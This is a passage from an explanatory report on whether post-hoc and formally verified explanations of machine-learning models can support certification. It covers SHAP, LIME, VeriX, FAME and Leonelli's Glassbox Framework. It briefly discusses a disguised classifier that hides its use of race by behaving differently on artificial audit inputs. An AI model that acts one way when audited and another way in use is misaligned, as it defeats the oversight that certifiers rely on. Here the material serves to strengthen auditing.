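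Comparing explanations with physics is useful when one breaks a known law, because the violation is a strong reason to investigate. An explanation that respects the law may still be unfaithful, and some tasks, such as recognising a runway, have no conservation law to check against. The other two uses could serve as warnings even if the attributions are unfaithful. For example, if a model erred on 8% of inputs with unstable attributions and 1% of the rest (invented figures), an operator could send the unstable cases to a person, and testers could check both error rates in the ordinary way. Vinuesa and colleagues do not work through a certification case, so the size of the difference in error rates in a real system is still unknown.

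### Models that people can read, and plain testing

An explanation of one output, such as "This borrower would still get the loan with a debt of 2", can be completely true without reproducing the model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes uses and build interpretable models instead. One of her arguments, which Hatherley and colleagues quote, is that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. That is right only for an explanation of a whole model.

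Her positive advice is harder to dispute. A certifier who can read the formula 2·income − debt knows, without SHAP scores, that the score falls as debt rises for every borrower. If the formula has no term for race, the certifier also knows that the model does not use race as an input, though a postcode may still carry the same information.

Readable models sometimes perform worse, and for some tasks nobody knows how to build one. For example, engineers use a neural network to recognise runways because they can't write the rules. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, makes the same point about large language models, which no one can replace with a decision tree. He agrees with Rudin about post-hoc explanations, and adds that a person who disputes a LIME explanation is disputing an approximation built by a different system, not the decision itself.

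Leonelli proposes the Glassbox Framework, in which a Bayesian network makes the decision instead of the language model. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Experts or legal authorities specify it before anyone uses the system. The language model reads the documents and suggests values for the variables, and the network calculates the result.

He illustrates this with a hypothetical claim for a state benefit. The network has variables for employment, income, residency and contributions. The language model classifies the claimant as unemployed with high confidence, but its result for income is unclear, with a weak signal that some comes in regularly. Because these two results are inconsistent, the system has the language model re-examine the evidence on income alone. The language model then reports no income, and the network gives a probability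 of 0.87 that the claimant is eligible. A claimant who disagrees can dispute a particular entry, such as the contribution record.

This seems a real improvement for certification because it breaks an untestable claim into testable ones. Nobody knows the right attribution scores for a language model, but a clerk can read the file and check whether the claimant has 18 months of contributions. Part of the system is still opaque, though a smaller part than before. If the language model reads some people's documents less accurately than others', the network will calculate correctly from bad inputs, and the tidy record may lead people to trust the error more than they should. Leonelli acknowledges both problems. He also says that the framework is "not a finished system" and that nobody has solved the step from free text to the network's variables.

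The critics' other alternative is to leave the model as it is and test its behaviour. An auditor could take 3,000 randomly chosen real records, change the race in each and rerun the model. If no decision changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that such a change would alter fewer than one decision in a thousand. This is far stronger assurance than the 53% or 90% from a clean explanation, and it doesn't depend on the quality of any attribution method. A disguised model may classify the altered records as artificial, so the auditor should also compare the model's decisions on real people of different races whose records are otherwise similar.

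Testing requires many trials when the tolerable failure rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that a detector fails less than once in a million landings, an applicant needs about three million landings without a failure, under realistic conditions. Some researchers therefore look for explanations with a mathematical guarantee.

### Explanations with a formal guarantee

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, describe a system that produces such explanations for neural networks. The explanation is a set A of input features. The guarantee is that, as long as the features in A keep their values, no change of up to ε in any of the others can alter the output by more than δ:

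if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in A, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

For a classifier, the label must stay the same. The guarantee comes from a verifier, a program that proves statements about all the inputs in a region without testing each one.

VeriX goes through the features in order. At each step, the verifier checks whether the output could change if the current feature, and all those already left out of the explanation, varied by up to ε. If it can't, VeriX leaves out the current feature too. Otherwise VeriX adds the feature to the explanation, and the verifier supplies an input that does change the output. Each feature in the explanation therefore comes with a counterexample that an auditor can run through the model.

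The loan model illustrates this result. Suppose the lender approves scores of 3 or more, and let ε be 1. The borrower with income 3 and debt 1 scores 5. If income falls by 1, the score drops to 3, which is still an approval, so the explanation can omit income. If debt then rises by 1 as well, the score drops to 2 and the lender refuses, so the explanation must include debt. The explanation is therefore "debt", and it is correct because, while debt stays at 1, no change of up to 1 in income will lead to a refusal.

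If VeriX starts with debt instead, it frees debt and has to keep income, so the explanation is "income". Both explanations are correct. VeriX would start with debt here because it begins with the features that affect the output least, which usually makes the explanation smaller. For images of handwritten digits, explanations contained an average of 181 of the 784 pixels with that order and 294 with a random order.

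A reviewer who saw the explanation "debt" might wrongly conclude that the model ignores income. The guarantee covers only one borrower's approval, and income decides the outcome for somebody closer to the threshold. Still, a formal explanation gives a guarantee about an individual case that SHAP can't. If switching a defendant's race alone would reverse the decision, and ε is large enough to cover the switch, race must appear in the explanation. An applicant for certification can't keep race out by training the model to behave differently on artificial inputs, because the verifier covers every input in the region, realistic or not.

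Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline, using 27-by-54-pixel greyscale images from a camera on the right wing. With ε at 5% of the brightness range, the explanations included the centreline and the more distant line. Some also included an empty patch at the bottom of the image, probably because the network has to detect where the centreline is absent.

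From this, a certifier could accept the precise claim that, while those pixels stay the same, changing the brightness of any others by up to 5% can't move the estimate by more than the agreed amount. The guarantee doesn't cover dirt on the lens, a shadow or another aircraft, which would change many pixels by far more than 5%. For traffic signs, Wu and colleagues mostly used an ε of 0.5%, little more than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

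They also compared VeriX with anchors, which are rule-based explanations that come without a proof. When they pasted the highlighted parts of 100 traffic signs onto 1,000 other images each, only 15 of the 100 anchors held every time. VeriX's explanations are proven to hold, but only against changes of up to ε. The two results aren't directly comparable, because replacing a whole background is a much harder test than dimming it slightly.

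Speed is the main obstacle. Verifying a typical image network exactly is NP-complete, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the network's size, and VeriX has to do it once for every pixel. One explanation took between 2 and 6 minutes on the small networks for the taxiing task, but almost two and a half hours on a convolutional network. An approximate verifier can handle bigger networks. Its guarantees still hold, but it sometimes fails to prove that a pixel can be left out, so the explanations may be larger than necessary.

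*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), written partly by Airbus employees, presents a way to free many pixels at once. Freeing several inputs together can be unsound even when each could be freed alone. In the loan model, the margin is 2 points, and income can use up 2 and debt 1, so either can be freed but not both. The method first calculates the most each pixel could contribute to a rival label, then frees as many pixels as the margin allows.

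On a convolutional network for traffic signs, Boumazouza and colleagues cut the average time from 185 seconds to 7.4 and got slightly smaller explanations than an improved version of VeriX. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, their explanations were slightly larger. They also report explanations for a ResNet, a deeper design with skip connections, trained on tiny colour photographs, and said in March 2026 that they believed these were the first for a network of that complexity. They warn that their estimates get looser as networks get deeper, and cite Marques-Silva, a leading researcher on formal explanations, for the view that exact reasoning takes too much computation for these methods to be used on large networks.

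### Smooth models and stated regions

Another route is to make the model simpler and keep the ordinary explanation. As Günther and colleagues proved, a gradient becomes informative if the model's slopes are limited in size and change slowly. Suppose the slope of a lender's score with respect to debt is −1 for one borrower, and can change by at most β for each unit of distance from that borrower. The slope then has to stay negative for every borrower within a distance of

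1/β

If β is 0.1, the certifier knows that the score falls as debt rises for everyone within 10 units, which may be all the lender's customers. If β is 10, the guarantee holds only within 0.1 units.

An applicant can enforce a small β during training, but the model then has less freedom to fit the data. A related constraint, training a network to resist small changes in its input, has had limited success on hard tasks. Boumazouza and colleagues note that even for robustly trained ImageNet classifiers, the regions that researchers can prove safe may span only a few pixels.

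If the whole model isn't smooth, the applicant can use the other remedy Günther and colleagues proposed and state a radius within which the gradient changes only slowly. But that claim needs proof, because tests on sampled inputs can disprove it but can't prove it.

The certifier also needs enough regions to cover the conditions of use. If each explanation holds within 0.1 units, and income and debt both range over 10 units, about 10,000 explanations would cover every borrower. With 20 such features, at least 10⁴⁰ would be needed. Stating regions is therefore practical when the model has only a few inputs or is smooth enough for large regions. If it is that smooth, the applicant may as well certify the smoothness.

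| Route | Cost | Largest system |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX with an exact verifier | 2 minutes to 3.6 hours for each explanation | A convolutional classifier of traffic signs |
| VeriX with an approximate verifier | 2.4 hours for each explanation on the largest network, with more pixels than necessary | A classifier of traffic signs with 106,416 ReLUs |
| FAME | 5 to 9 seconds for each explanation on digits and traffic signs, sometimes with more pixels than necessary | A ResNet for tiny colour photographs |
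| Smooth or robust model | Less freedom to fit the data | ImageNet classifiers, with very small proven regions |
| Explanation with a stated region | A proof for each region, and enough regions to cover all uses | None: the result is a theorem |

Each of these systems is small or has narrow guarantees. A runway detector that takes full-size colour photographs is a much harder case than a system that takes taxiway images of 1,458 grey pixels.

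### Conditions for accepting an explanation

Before anyone generates an explanation, the applicant and certifier should agree on the method, its settings and the reference data, and write down which results would count against the claim. If they don't specify those results in advance, a reviewer can interpret any heat map as supporting the claim, for example by deciding afterwards that the highlighted grass beside the runway is a sensible cue.

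The certifier, or someone working for it, should compute the explanations from the frozen weights on inputs that it has drawn at random. This helps even with the disguised COMPAS classifier. If the certifier draws 20 defendants, the probability that every SHAP explanation is clean is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, for a race-blind model and 0.84²⁰, or 3%, for the disguised one. Twenty clean explanations would therefore raise the certifier's confidence that the model ignores race from 50% to 92%, compared with 53% after one. This calculation assumes that the 20 results are independent, and it would not hold for a better disguise. All of the disguised model's LIME explanations were clean, so computing more of them would not have helped.

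The method also needs known error rates, which the applicant can measure by planting faults in copies of the system. The measured rates of missed faults and false alarms then replace the assumed 10% and 95% in the calculation above.

Each suspicious explanation should lead to an experiment that changes the suspected feature and reruns the model. The applicant should log every such explanation, including those it dismissed, with the experiment and its result. A log of several real faults that were found and corrected is evidence that the method can find faults in this system. An empty log could mean that the model is sound or that the method misses faults, and the planted faults help distinguish the two.

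The conditions do not all apply to every use:

| Condition | Lead | Support | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody confirms suspicious results by experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Method, settings, reference data and failing result fixed in advance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Certifier computes the explanations on inputs it has drawn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Known rates of missed faults and false alarms | No | Yes | Yes, unless there is a proof |
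| Proof that covers the whole claim and all conditions of use | No | No | Yes, or a miss rate low enough for the risk |

Retraining changes the model, so the applicant would have to repeat the work after each update. To find out which column applies, a certifier can remove the explanation from the applicant's argument and check whether the remaining evidence still supports the claim. If it doesn't, the explanation was the main ground for the claim, even if the applicant called it something else.
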